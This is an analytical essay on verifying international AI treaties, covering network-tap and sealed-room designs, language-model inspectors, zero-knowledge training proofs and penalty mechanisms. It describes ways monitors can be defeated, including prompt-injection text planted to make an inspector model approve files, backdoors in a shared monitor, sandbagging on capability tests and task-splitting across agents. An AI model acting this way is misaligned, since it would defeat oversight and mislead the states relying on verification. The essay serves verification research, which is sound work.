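A government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret intelligence may expose its sources, but it can show commercial satellite images to anyone. With 3D printing, a manufacturer could open its digital files to prove it has made nothing forbidden, but the same technology could also help a state rebuild weapons it had dismantled.

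The table's pessimistic verdict on AI applies to its use inside cooperative inspections. Vaynman expects AI to make agreements easier where each side checks the other from outside, for instance by searching satellite images for mobile missiles. In a cooperative inspection, showing an algorithm to a rival could reveal much more than the inspection method, because governments keep their algorithms secret and may use them for other military work. Even the owner can't fully explain what a neural network does. The host also no longer knows what it needs to hide, because AI might combine a harmless-looking detail with other data.

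She also worried that a cheat could fool image classifiers or flood the monitors with fake pictures. Her examples include stickers that make a system misread a street sign. This evidence is probably out of date, but the problem of secrecy remains because it doesn't depend on AI being unreliable. A more capable system detects cheating better, but it also gives the state hosting it more to worry about. She proposes that rivals develop the monitoring tool together from the start, so that neither has to rely on the other's claims about what the tool can do.

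### The technology under control

A treaty may also limit AI itself. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for controlling a technology depend on how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and on its integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need to see more, and when integration is high, they learn more that is unrelated to the treaty.

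They call the combination of the two a "dead zone". To test the idea, they classified 24 weapons technologies over 29 periods, some going back centuries. Five periods fell in the dead zone, including cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology since 1970. Only one of the five produced an agreement, the ban on biological weapons, which has no verification system. Anti-satellite weapons show why agreement is difficult in the dead zone. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle to count as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress that they could expose sensitive information about other systems.

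Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology is separate from most other military activity. West German officials in 1967 feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors, but raised no concern about inspectors learning about the rest of their defences. Governments could therefore accept intrusive nuclear inspections.

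Vaynman and Volpe classified the 29 periods themselves and judge that 23 strongly support their theory. Some of these judgments are generous. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support, although their table records no attempt to limit them. The claim about the dead zone also rests on only five periods.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the 1972 missile talks after a similar effort failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed too. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft from similar pads with the same boosters, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. Both accounts may be partly right, since no one could have used satellites to count silos before the satellites existed.

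Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their conclusion fits a treaty on military AI better than a cap on training. A cap that covers every large run, whatever its purpose, doesn't require anyone to tell military from civilian use. The American consultants of 1946 took the same approach when they proposed to forbid all national plutonium reactors. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from other computing, and the data centres would still hold many unrelated secrets. Daley puts large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology because they are big industrial installations that need a lot of power and cooling but serve many purposes at once.

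### How the problems feed each other

The worked example treated the need and the tolerance as separate numbers, but Daley's main claim is that they influence each other. A state that fears what a rival could infer from its data provides less of it, which leaves the rival less sure that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement, and officials whose consent it needs, use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusion, which strengthens the original fear.

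AI speeds this up in two ways. It allows stronger inferences from limited data, which increases the fear of disclosure. Better training methods also let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a training run within the limit might still produce what the limit was meant to prevent, which increases the doubt. In the example, a deal at 0.3 to 0.5 could disappear as the need rises and the tolerance falls.

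Daley argues from nuclear history and offers no measurements, so it is unclear how strong this loop would be. The loop can also reverse. When the United States realised in the 1980s that its inspection demands would open its own plants to inspectors, it asked for less, and agreement became easier. Reciprocity may limit the loop, provided both sides have comparable secrets to protect.

The step where opponents raise the standard draws on the arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher. According to Daley, she found in her history of nuclear verification that monitoring capability does not determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, because instruments have detection limits and measurable false alarm rates. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, as they did over the inspection numbers of 1963. In *Rethinking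 the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) similarly complains that treating arms control as mainly technical "gives short shrift to political factors".

If she is right, the floor in the model is partly a political choice, and a better sensor may lead opponents to ask for more. Coe and Vaynman think instead that domestic politics is a serious obstacle only because the trade-off is usually severe, so neither side will accept the intrusion needed to satisfy the other's hawks. The 1999 test-ban vote is evidence against their view, since some senators' doubts were about American warheads rather than foreign cheating.

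Their own account of the 1987 treaty also supports Gallagher's argument. Soviet leaders came to tolerate inspections, after long opposing them, largely because they decided that the military was hiding waste and incompetence more than vital secrets. Vaynman has since given politics more weight herself. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), her book on the design of arms control, uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible.

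### Who owns the monitor

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor belongs to A and everything it finds goes to A, which makes access dangerous for B. The model captures the fear of espionage but almost entirely omits distrust of inspectors, because A sometimes misses cheating but never accuses B falsely. An AI monitor that one rival built and controlled could both spy and make false accusations, and the model doesn't show how much B would object to it.

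Both states in the model also know exactly how good the monitoring is. This assumption is plausible for a camera but much less so for a secret AI system. A host that doesn't know what a monitor can infer has to plan for the worst case.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. In principle this avoids the trade-off entirely, but they add that both sides must trust the third party to be able and willing to do its job. An AI monitor that nobody owned would be attractive for this role, but the two sides would then distrust its makers unless they could check the makers' work. They could develop the monitor jointly, though their developers would have to keep working together through years of mutual suspicion.

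The model has no court, council or enforcer. B complies because A would otherwise stop rewarding it and return to competition. If verification were good enough and leaked little enough information, rivals could have a working agreement without giving up any enforcement power. That depends on the injured state responding to violations, which Ikle doubted, and it works best between two states that can each hurt the other. A small country has much less to threaten a great power with.

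### A state that expects to win

In the model, monitoring that leaks nothing makes a deal possible even when one state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon, as long as the other state offers it as much as it could expect to gain by racing. A government that expects a decisive lead in AI may still refuse, because several of the model's assumptions would not hold.

To reach a settlement, the two states have to agree about who would win. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race for a prize worth 1, and that racing would cost each of them 0.1. Each will then want at least 0.6 in a settlement, and together those demands exceed the value of the prize. Monitoring might bring their estimates closer together, but a state can know how many chips its rival is using and still not know whose researchers will win the race.

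The deal also depends on the leader keeping its lead. In the model, a broken deal returns both states to the position they would have been in without one, so B can always go back to arming if A stops keeping its side. But if an AI leader pauses for two years, its rivals may catch up, particularly if the deal restrains them less. Its threat to resume the race would then be much weaker, and the rivals would have less reason to keep their promises. The states must also be able to divide what they are competing for, and it is hard to see what share of permanent military dominance a government would accept in return for giving up the rest.

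Finally, a monitor can harm the leading state even if it reveals only its official finding. Vaynman notes that filtering does not help when the information that proves compliance also makes the state vulnerable, such as the location of its bases. For a state about to pull ahead, the start of a very large training run is this kind of information, because an accurate report of it gives everyone else time to react. Daley accepts that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to take part.

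He limits his proposal to rivals who expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small lead would become a monopoly. Those beliefs may change. Daley notes that improvements in AI can change how decisive governments expect the race to be, so a government that accepted monitoring when the race looked even might want to leave the agreement once it thought it was winning.

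## What AI-based verification can show and what it leaks: technical designs and tests

The formal models represent a monitor with two numbers, the chance that it catches cheating and the amount of information it leaks. Engineers have now published designs detailed enough to roughly estimate both. These designs cover observing and judging compliance, but not imposing penalties.

### One design, step by step

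In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, published Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a plan for checking a rival state's data centres. Cankaya calls it a working draft and invites experts to point out its errors. One state, the prover, owns the data centre, and another, the verifier, wants evidence of what runs there. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government that colludes with all its companies to break the rules in secret and the verifier is a government that wants to steal the prover's models and data.

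Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot that runs in the data centre.

1. The question enters a group of servers and the answer leaves over the same cable. A network tap, a device that copies whatever passes along a cable, records both as a stream of bytes without interpreting them.
2. The tap turns each batch of bytes into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the original bytes can recompute the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the bytes.
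3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover an identical copy of the outgoing signal, and the prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap added nothing.
4. The prover stores the original bytes, with a log of what each stretch of traffic was.
5. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends the list through a one-way cable to a sealed evaluation room inside the data centre.
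6. The prover hands over the bytes behind those hashes. Computers in the room check that the two match, so the prover can't substitute something innocent, and rerun the work to check that the declared model really produced that answer.
7. The computers then screen the work against the treaty: whether it was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the purpose was forbidden.
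8. At least three sets of computers do all this separately. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. If their verdicts agree, a result leaves the room in a format that both states fixed in advance. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

Coe and Vaynman describe a third party that reports only whether a state complies. The sealed room is an attempt to build one from machines whose owners distrust each other.

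Other designs depend on finding a chip that both rivals can trust, a search Cankaya thinks researchers should largely abandon. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades on the same problem and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore proposes that each state rely only on chips from its own factories, and that both inspect only parts too simple to hide logic, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres.

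| Part | Why the prover can accept it | Why the verifier can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | It recomputes every hash that leaves | It chose the taps, and sensors and guards protect them |
| Splitters, one-way cables, enclosures | Joint inspection | Joint inspection |
| Sealed evaluation room | Its own computers see every result before release | Its own computers reach a verdict |
| Fast AI chips that rerun the work | They sit behind the room's air gap | They never receive the answer that they are supposed to reproduce |
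| Guards and inspectors | Mixed teams watch each other | Cameras record who enters |

Rerunning a large model requires fast commercial chips, which neither side can fully vet. The verifier's own small, simple computer therefore sends such a chip the question but not the answer the prover claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

### What random checks can catch

The evaluation room examines only a small sample. If a share *p* of the recorded work breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* random items, the chance of catching at least one violation is

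P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation that makes up 1 per cent of the work. A violation that makes up 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers do not grow with the size of the data centre, which keeps the amount of checking small. If the forbidden run on 10,000 chips from the opening example took place in a fleet of 200,000, it would use 5 per cent of the fleet. Then 59 checks spread evenly over chip time would catch it with 95 per cent probability, provided that each check recognises a violation and no traffic avoids the taps.

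Sampling can easily miss rare violations. In Cankaya's example, a fleet handles about 17 billion requests a day and the verifier checks roughly 11,000. If a day's checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of requests were forbidden, which could still be almost 5 million requests. A state that put an approved model to 1,000 forbidden uses a day would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being caught each day, or around 20 per cent over a year. Sampling therefore suits a cap on training much better than a ban on particular uses.

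Ordinary use of a model is easier to tap than training. Chips that answer questions can work in groups of a few hundred, with little traffic in and out of each group. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the monitored perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise, the taps must handle much heavier traffic inside it.

Cankaya relies, as Ikle did, on cheats fearing the consequences of being caught, but the design can raise only the chance of catching them.

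Some of the equipment already exists. The Frankfurt stock exchange monitors its network with 60 tapping devices, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. But nobody has yet built the simple, hard-wired circuit a treaty would need to strip hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya also leaves open how to install the equipment securely, how to power it and where the verifier's end of the link would be. Amodo, an engineering firm working on taps, asks companies and governments in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* which claims they most need to check, because some tools can check only one.

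### A language model as the inspector

Rerunning a calculation can show which model produced an answer, but judging whether the answer helped someone plan a cyberattack requires reading the material. Cankaya's plan gives that job to "inspector agents", language models that work inside the sealed room. In an early demonstration that Cankaya describes, Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's model Claude examine readings such as power use and temperature and decide whether chips were training a model or running one.

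*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested a fuller version of the idea in April 2026. Rowstron, who works at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs code the machine's owner can't read or alter and that can prove which code ran. The owner of the secret files first commits to a hash of every file, so that any change during the audit would be detectable. A language model in the sealed environment then searches and reads the files. The outside party can ask it questions, but a hard-coded filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. The owner caps the number of questions, for instance at 40.

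Rowstron took 21 published software projects, each described in a research paper, and treated their code as secret. A second AI system, acting for the outside party, broke each of five broad questions into many small ones. The first two broad questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from the code. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no all 42 times. With the right paper, it answered yes 37 times out of 42, and Rowstron inspected the other five answers and judged them correct.

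The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how professional it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The code was the same in both rounds, so the answers should not have changed, but 18 of the 63 did (29 per cent). Rowstron puts the figure at less than 20 per cent, which is right only if the total includes the first two questions. He says the changed answers were mostly borderline cases, but a treaty's disputes would be about borderline cases. The system also called one project complete when, according to a second AI tool with full access, its source files contained no working code.

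Conditions in these tests were easier than real ones. No one was trying to cheat, and Rowstron emulated the sealed hardware because the test computer lacked it. He also used Google's Gemini model over the internet, so parts of the "secret" files went to Google. A smaller model could run entirely inside the sealed environment, but he expects it to judge less well.

A dishonest owner could also plant text in the files that instructs the model to approve them, an attack known as prompt injection. Rowstron accepts that he can't prevent this and relies on deterrence, because the planted text becomes part of a record that both sides have signed. However, the system encrypts the detailed record so that only the owner can read it. Rowstron imagines the owner producing it in court, but two rival governments have no court that could order either of them to do so.

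### What the 80-bit limit assumes

Rowstron calculates that a session can leak at most about 80 bits, because each of its 40 answers is a choice among four options and so carries at most two bits. That is too little to hold a 256-bit encryption key and far too little to hold a model's weights.

The calculation assumes that information leaves only through the answers, but the time the system takes to reply may also reveal something about what it found. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but he did not build this.

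It also assumes that the number of sessions stays small. Seven of his 21 audits used more than 40 questions in total, and one used 54, which could leak 108 bits if a whole audit counted as one session. The protection for short secrets disappears over several sessions. An outsider could extract a 256-bit key piece by piece in seven sessions at one bit per question, or in four at the theoretical maximum.

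The most doubtful assumption is that the number of bits leaked measures the harm. A single bit can reveal whether a certain site does weapons work, and nine yes-or-no questions are enough to find the day of the year on which a state plans to start a training run. Rowstron would let the owner approve each question in advance. This would stop such probing, but a state with something to hide could also reject the questions it feared.

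### Proving a training run without showing it

Cryptography might make the sealed room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so no device under the verifier's control would have to handle the prover's secrets. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems into those that prove a given model produced an output, those that prove each step of training, and those that prove some property of the training or its result.

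Proofs about outputs are the most advanced. Cankaya cites one system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. According to the report on *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible "in coming years". The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder". One system took about 15 minutes to prove each step of training a modest image classifier, and a frontier training run has millions of steps.

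In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove what a model can do instead of how its developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't tune the model to it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second. This method could support a treaty that limits capabilities, but it can't enforce a cap on computing. A state could also train the declared model to do badly on tests or keep a better model elsewhere.

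The most ambitious proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), describes a system for proving that a long training run followed a declared procedure. Before the run, the trainer publishes hashes of its training specification, data and starting weights. During the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. The auditor's taps hash the traffic between servers, so that the trainer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

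The auditor then picks a step and some numbers within it at random. The trainer reruns that step from stored weights and produces a proof that the chosen numbers follow from the declared procedure. The auditor learns neither the weights nor the model's design. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a calculation are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing all of them. Each proof also adds the step's operations to a running total, and no valid proof exists once the total passes the declared limit. The trainer can then no longer prove that it is complying, but its chips keep working, unlike in proposals for hardware that blocks forbidden use.

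Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. An earlier estimate put the slowdown from existing methods at about 500,000 times. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give the same result every time, which they normally don't because rounding depends on the order of the additions. The measurements behind this figure come from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, whereas the cost estimate is for a 405-billion-parameter model.

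Their paper offers a blueprint and some component measurements, but it lists the system's headline performance figures as "not yet measured". Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full training step in the arithmetic that chips use, even for a model with a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it fails. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. A co-author's funding request on Manifund, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, asks for about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months and lists experiments and prototypes as future work.

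The design also leaves out much of current practice. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which activate only some of their parts for each word. It does not cover runs spread over several data centres, or the reinforcement learning that developers use after the main training run to produce reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, proposes protocols for proving that no frontier training took place. The protocols test for "compartmentalization", a property that ordinary use of a model naturally has and that, according to the paper, frontier training can't have. If the protocols work, a state could show that a data centre obeys a training cap without declaring what the data centre is used for.

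Cryptography is limited when a check depends on judgement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that relies on an outside source, such as a human expert or an experiment. Such a method becomes possible if the source signs each answer, but both states would then have to trust whoever holds the signing key.

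### False alarms

Even a perfect record of a mismatch does not show its cause. A wrong hash may come from a secret training run, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya fears that cheaters will pass off violations as malfunctions, and that a verifier who treats every malfunction as a violation will wreck the agreement.

Chips also make silent errors, which are miscalculations that trigger no alarm. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million chip-hours. They want statistical tests that can tell these errors from deliberate changes, but such tests don't exist yet. Cankaya wants both states to agree in advance on a series of deeper investigations that ends in a clear finding, and considers the content of those investigations partly a political question.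 For automatic penalties, the inability to tell errors from deliberate changes matters more than the accuracy of the sensors.

### How ready the technology is

| Capability | Status |
|---|---|
| Tapping ordinary networks | In commercial use |
| Taps that rivals can use against each other | Designed; some parts exist |
| Exact reruns of a model's calculations | Prototype, shown on a 4-billion-parameter model |
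| AI inspector limited to four answers | Prototype, on public code with emulated sealed hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | Demonstrated up to about 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run | Proposed |
| Finding hidden data centres | Intelligence work and whistleblowers; success uncertain |

Three surveys assess the field as a whole. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, is the most hopeful. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is much less hopeful about small AI devices in weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers mostly at RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews. It outlines a plausible answer to every technical obstacle it identified,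 but concludes that cheats would probably get around monitoring by chips or attached devices until there is much more research. The other methods it covers, which are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them.

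These judgements differ less than they seem to. All three surveys conclude that states could verify a good deal, but only with work or access that governments have not yet provided. The last suggestion, having inspectors walk through data centres to make up for missing technology, brings back the fear of espionage that the technology was meant to reduce.

The plans disagree more sharply about whether rivals can share computing hardware that both trust. The Oxford scheme needs a data centre that both rivals have verified and that can run private computations, and the RAND-linked paper lists small, jointly secured clusters among the things to build. Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever jointly trust a complex processor and would instead have each side's machines check the other's. If Cankaya is right, the more optimistic timetables depend on a jointly trusted processor, which arms control researchers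 have already failed to build.

### What stays out of sight

Every design in this section monitors only places that the verifier knows about, so a tap in a declared data centre detects nothing in an undeclared one. The RAND-linked paper treats the search for hidden sites as a separate task, in which chip features and taps can do little and verifiers must rely mostly on spies and whistleblowers.

Some forbidden work may also be too small to detect. The RAND-linked paper focuses on thousands of chips running for several months. One thousand H100s at full speed would reach the draft treaty's limit in about 12 days, so verifying a treaty that strict would require detecting smaller and shorter runs than those the paper focuses on.

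The better training methods that worried Daley are even harder to detect, because a researcher who discovers one leaves no unusual trace in power use or network traffic. Inspectors could look for them only by reading research code and correspondence, the material a state would most want to protect. The RAND-linked paper acknowledges that even perfect verification of a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose.

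### Whom the two states would have to trust

These designs reduce distrust of inspectors more for some questions than for others, but do not eliminate it. In Rowstron's system, both states must trust the maker of the sealed processor, because the maker's key certifies that the right code is running. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet 2024) describes an early proof of concept that also relied on security features built into hardware. Between Washington and Beijing, this only shifts doubts about loyalty from the inspector to the chip company, and Chinese officials have already voiced suspicion of Nvidia's chips.

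Cankaya's system does better on questions of fact. To check whether a certain model produced a certain answer, each state repeats the calculation on its own computer, and two computers that have not been tampered with get the same result. Neither state has to trust the other's machine. The states still have to worry about who installed the cables, who guards the room and who could have swapped a component, but inspectors have long experience with these problems.

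If each state brings its own language model, however, the models will sometimes disagree on questions of judgement even when no state is cheating, and Rowstron's tests suggest that this could happen often. Under Cankaya's design, no result leaves the room unless the computers agree. One of those computers belongs to the prover, so a cheating prover could block any finding by making its computer disagree, which would bring back a form of the veto at the judging step. Disagreement triggers an investigation, but a government that has broken the rules would probably prefer a murky investigation to a clear verdict.

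Alternatively, the two states could agree on a single model. Each would then have to worry about who trained it and whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal triggers. Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an open problem. The states could examine the model together before they sign, but a prover with a copy can practise fooling it in private and use only the tricks that work. Joint development, which Vaynman recommends, wouldn't prevent this, because every joint developer would have a copy.

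### Whether less leaks

The fear of espionage falls more than the distrust does. Daley's worry about stored reports applies much less to Cankaya's design, where the verifier stores only hashes, and better AI does not turn a hash back into a model or a customer's question. The number of hashes would still rise and fall with traffic, which might show how busy a site was. A forwarding device can obscure the timing by releasing hashes in batches or at random times, but the total would still be visible.

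A rival that used one of Rowstron's 80-bit sessions every day for a year would collect at most about 29,000 bits, roughly a page of text. A human inspector could learn more on one visit. But the rival would choose the questions, and a page of answers could still contain the most important facts about a weapons programme.

Cankaya applies a stricter standard because the evaluation room handles model weights and customer data, and warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The verifier's own computer could leak by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The other computers would disagree, no result would be released, and its absence would reveal one bit. The states would therefore need to set a quota for honest errors and investigate when one side exceeded it.

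A verifier that suspects cheating can go back to last year's traffic and test it with this year's software, so it is risky for the prover to rely on tricks that later software might catch. But the prover must then keep the original data, or the means to reproduce it, for as long as the verifier may ask for it. Checking the data in a room at each data centre keeps secrets on site but gives thieves many rooms to attack. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its most sensitive data out of the building.

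## Arguments about penalties fixed in advance: credibility, discretion and the way out

Even if monitoring worked perfectly, governments would still have to decide how to respond to a violation. The argument for deciding this in advance comes largely from research on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

### The commitment problem

War poses the same puzzle as an arms race, because rivals could agree on the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they often don't. Sometimes they disagree about who would win, like the two states that each expected to win an AI race. But even when they agree about the odds, a deal can fail because one state will later have a reason to break it and nobody will be able to stop that state. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

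Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, but its rival's growth will cut this to 40 per cent within five years. The prize is worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The stronger state can expect 0.7 from a war now. Its rival would be willing to promise it 0.7 permanently, since the rival could expect only 0.1 from a war today. In five years, though, the rival could expect 0.5 from a war, so it would demand at least that much despite its promise. The stronger state can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

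A penalty can make the bargain hold. The rival would gain 0.2 by breaking its promise, so a penalty worth slightly more than 0.2 would deter it if the penalty were certain. If the rival believes that a council of governments would impose the penalty only one time in four, the penalty has to be worth more than 0.8. Penalties that large are hard to find, and governments are even more reluctant to impose them than smaller ones. This is the best argument for taking the decision away from the council.

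AI is likely to make the problem worse, because a fast-moving technology can quickly shift power between states. *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a leading state that promises to share the benefits of AI with countries that lag behind. The further the leading state pulls ahead, the less those countries could do if it stopped sharing, so they have reason to doubt the promise from the start.

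The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is more credible when its maker cannot call it off. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has more reason to believe it will fight. A council that can forgive a violator keeps the option of backing down. Its members will come under pressure to forgive, and a state considering cheating knows this.

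Fixing a penalty in advance also takes away discretion and a way out. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme case called the Doomsday Machine, a computer that would destroy the world if its sensors reported certain Soviet acts. Hardly any threat could be more credible, but Kahn rejected the machine, partly because nobody could control it if something went wrong. Nobody proposes a treaty like that, but any penalty that nobody can stop carries a smaller version of the same risk.

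### Paying to break the rule

Many trade agreements contain escape clauses, which offer one way to soften this conflict. These clauses let a government temporarily suspend some of its obligations when it is under severe pressure at home. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that such clauses can make agreements possible that governments would otherwise refuse, as long as governments must give something up to use them.

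Suppose that an agreement is worth 2 a year to a government. In nine years out of ten, breaking it would bring the government an extra 1. In the tenth year there is a recession, and keeping to the agreement would cost the government 30, perhaps because it would lose an election. If the government can never suspend the agreement, it loses 1.2 a year on average and should refuse to sign. If a clause lets it suspend the agreement for a bad year by paying 5, it gains 1.3 a year on average (leaving aside what its partner's own suspensions cost it) and should sign. It also has no reason to abuse the clause in a normal year, because it would be paying 5 to gain 1. A fee of 50 would bring back the original problem, because suspending the agreement would cost more than keeping to it even in a recession, and a fee of 0.5 would make the agreement worthless, because the government would suspend it every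 year.

A price of this kind can be automatic, because the parties set it in advance and nobody votes on it. Each government can still decide whether to pay. Fixed prices might work well for minor breaches of an AI treaty, such as late declarations or a week's delay in admitting inspectors. They would also partly address Ifft's worry about zero tolerance, since the price of a trivial breach would be small.

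The idea works much less well for the central promise not to train a dangerous model. A tariff does its harm gradually, and the injured country can retaliate in kind until the tariff ends. Whoever completes a forbidden training run can keep the model. If that model might bring a decisive advantage, any fee a government could afford would be too low.

### Money deposited beforehand

Reinsberg proposed in 2020 that states could bind themselves with "smart treaties". These would use a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. A program stored on the blockchain, called a smart contract, would make payments when its conditions were met. This would happen without an order from any government, and governments could not easily stop the payments.

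Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, imagines two states on the brink of war that each agree to pay the other a penalty for attacking first. If one claims that an attack has taken place and the other denies it, the program enforcing the penalty cannot determine who is right, because it can process only information that someone has put on the blockchain.

Reinsberg suggested two sources for that information. One was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely traders think the event is. Such a market normally needs a trusted outsider to declare the outcome. Lehmann argues that without one, the price has no basis and traders can manipulate it. The other source was internet-connected sensors, which he considers possible in principle but unlikely to earn enough trust. A fault could trigger an accidental payment, and whoever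 ran the sensors would become the trusted outsider.

AI-based verification might do better than the sensors, because a design like Cankaya's has no single operator that both states must trust. The states would still have to settle questions of judgement, such as whether a border clash counts as an attack.

Funding the penalties is a harder obstacle. Lehmann compares a smart treaty to a ticket machine, which can only give out what is already inside it. Each state would have to deposit its penalty beforehand. This is an escrow account, which states can already set up with a neutral bank. Iran deposited about $4 billion in 1981 as part of the deal that ended the American hostage crisis, and Libya deposited about $4.6 billion in 2003 to have sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing lifted (both in 2024 prices). A blockchain would put the money beyond any one country's jurisdiction, but the currency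 could lose its value, and anyone who stole the arbitrator's password could send the deposits to either side.

People may be able to override even a program that nobody is supposed to stop. In 2016 someone exploited an error in a smart contract on Ethereum, a large blockchain, and took about $50 million. The community that ran Ethereum rewrote the blockchain's record to undo the theft.

A deposit cannot deter a state that expects to gain more than it has put in. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and Russia kept fighting. Russia had not agreed to that penalty in advance, so the comparison is loose, but the frozen sum was more than 60 times Libya's deposit. Escrow looks better suited to collecting escape fees than to deterring a nuclear power that has decided to break out.

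### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

Another approach acts on the people and machines that would carry out the violation. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their AI agents to follow orders unless an order would breach a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply and consider their possible readings. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a human arbitral body. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty and refuse if the risk exceeded the level the treaty allowed.

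The proposal responds to the likely loss of a check on treaty-breaking as governments automate. When a government orders its officials to break a treaty, some may refuse, leak the order or worry about prosecution. AI agents that were loyal to the government and indifferent to the law would remove this check. Experiments cited in the article found that machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. Treaty-following agents would restore the check and could make it stronger.

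This is prevention more than punishment, so it would avoid the danger of an irreversible penalty. It could also help with the benefit-sharing problem, because agents that manage a leading state's resources could transfer the agreed share without a new decision each year.

The agents would still have to interpret the treaty. A government's lawyers look for the most favourable reading they can defend, and governments will probably want their agents to do the same, so two agents could read one clause differently. Rivals might also try to influence an agent's reading. International law lets an interpreter consider how the parties have applied a treaty, and a state could flood the internet with false evidence of that practice. The article cites the Pravda network, a group of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests,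 leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. Drafters could reduce the danger by limiting the agents to an authenticated record.

A state can create a different gap by dividing a forbidden task among several agents, each of which may correctly conclude that its own part is legal.

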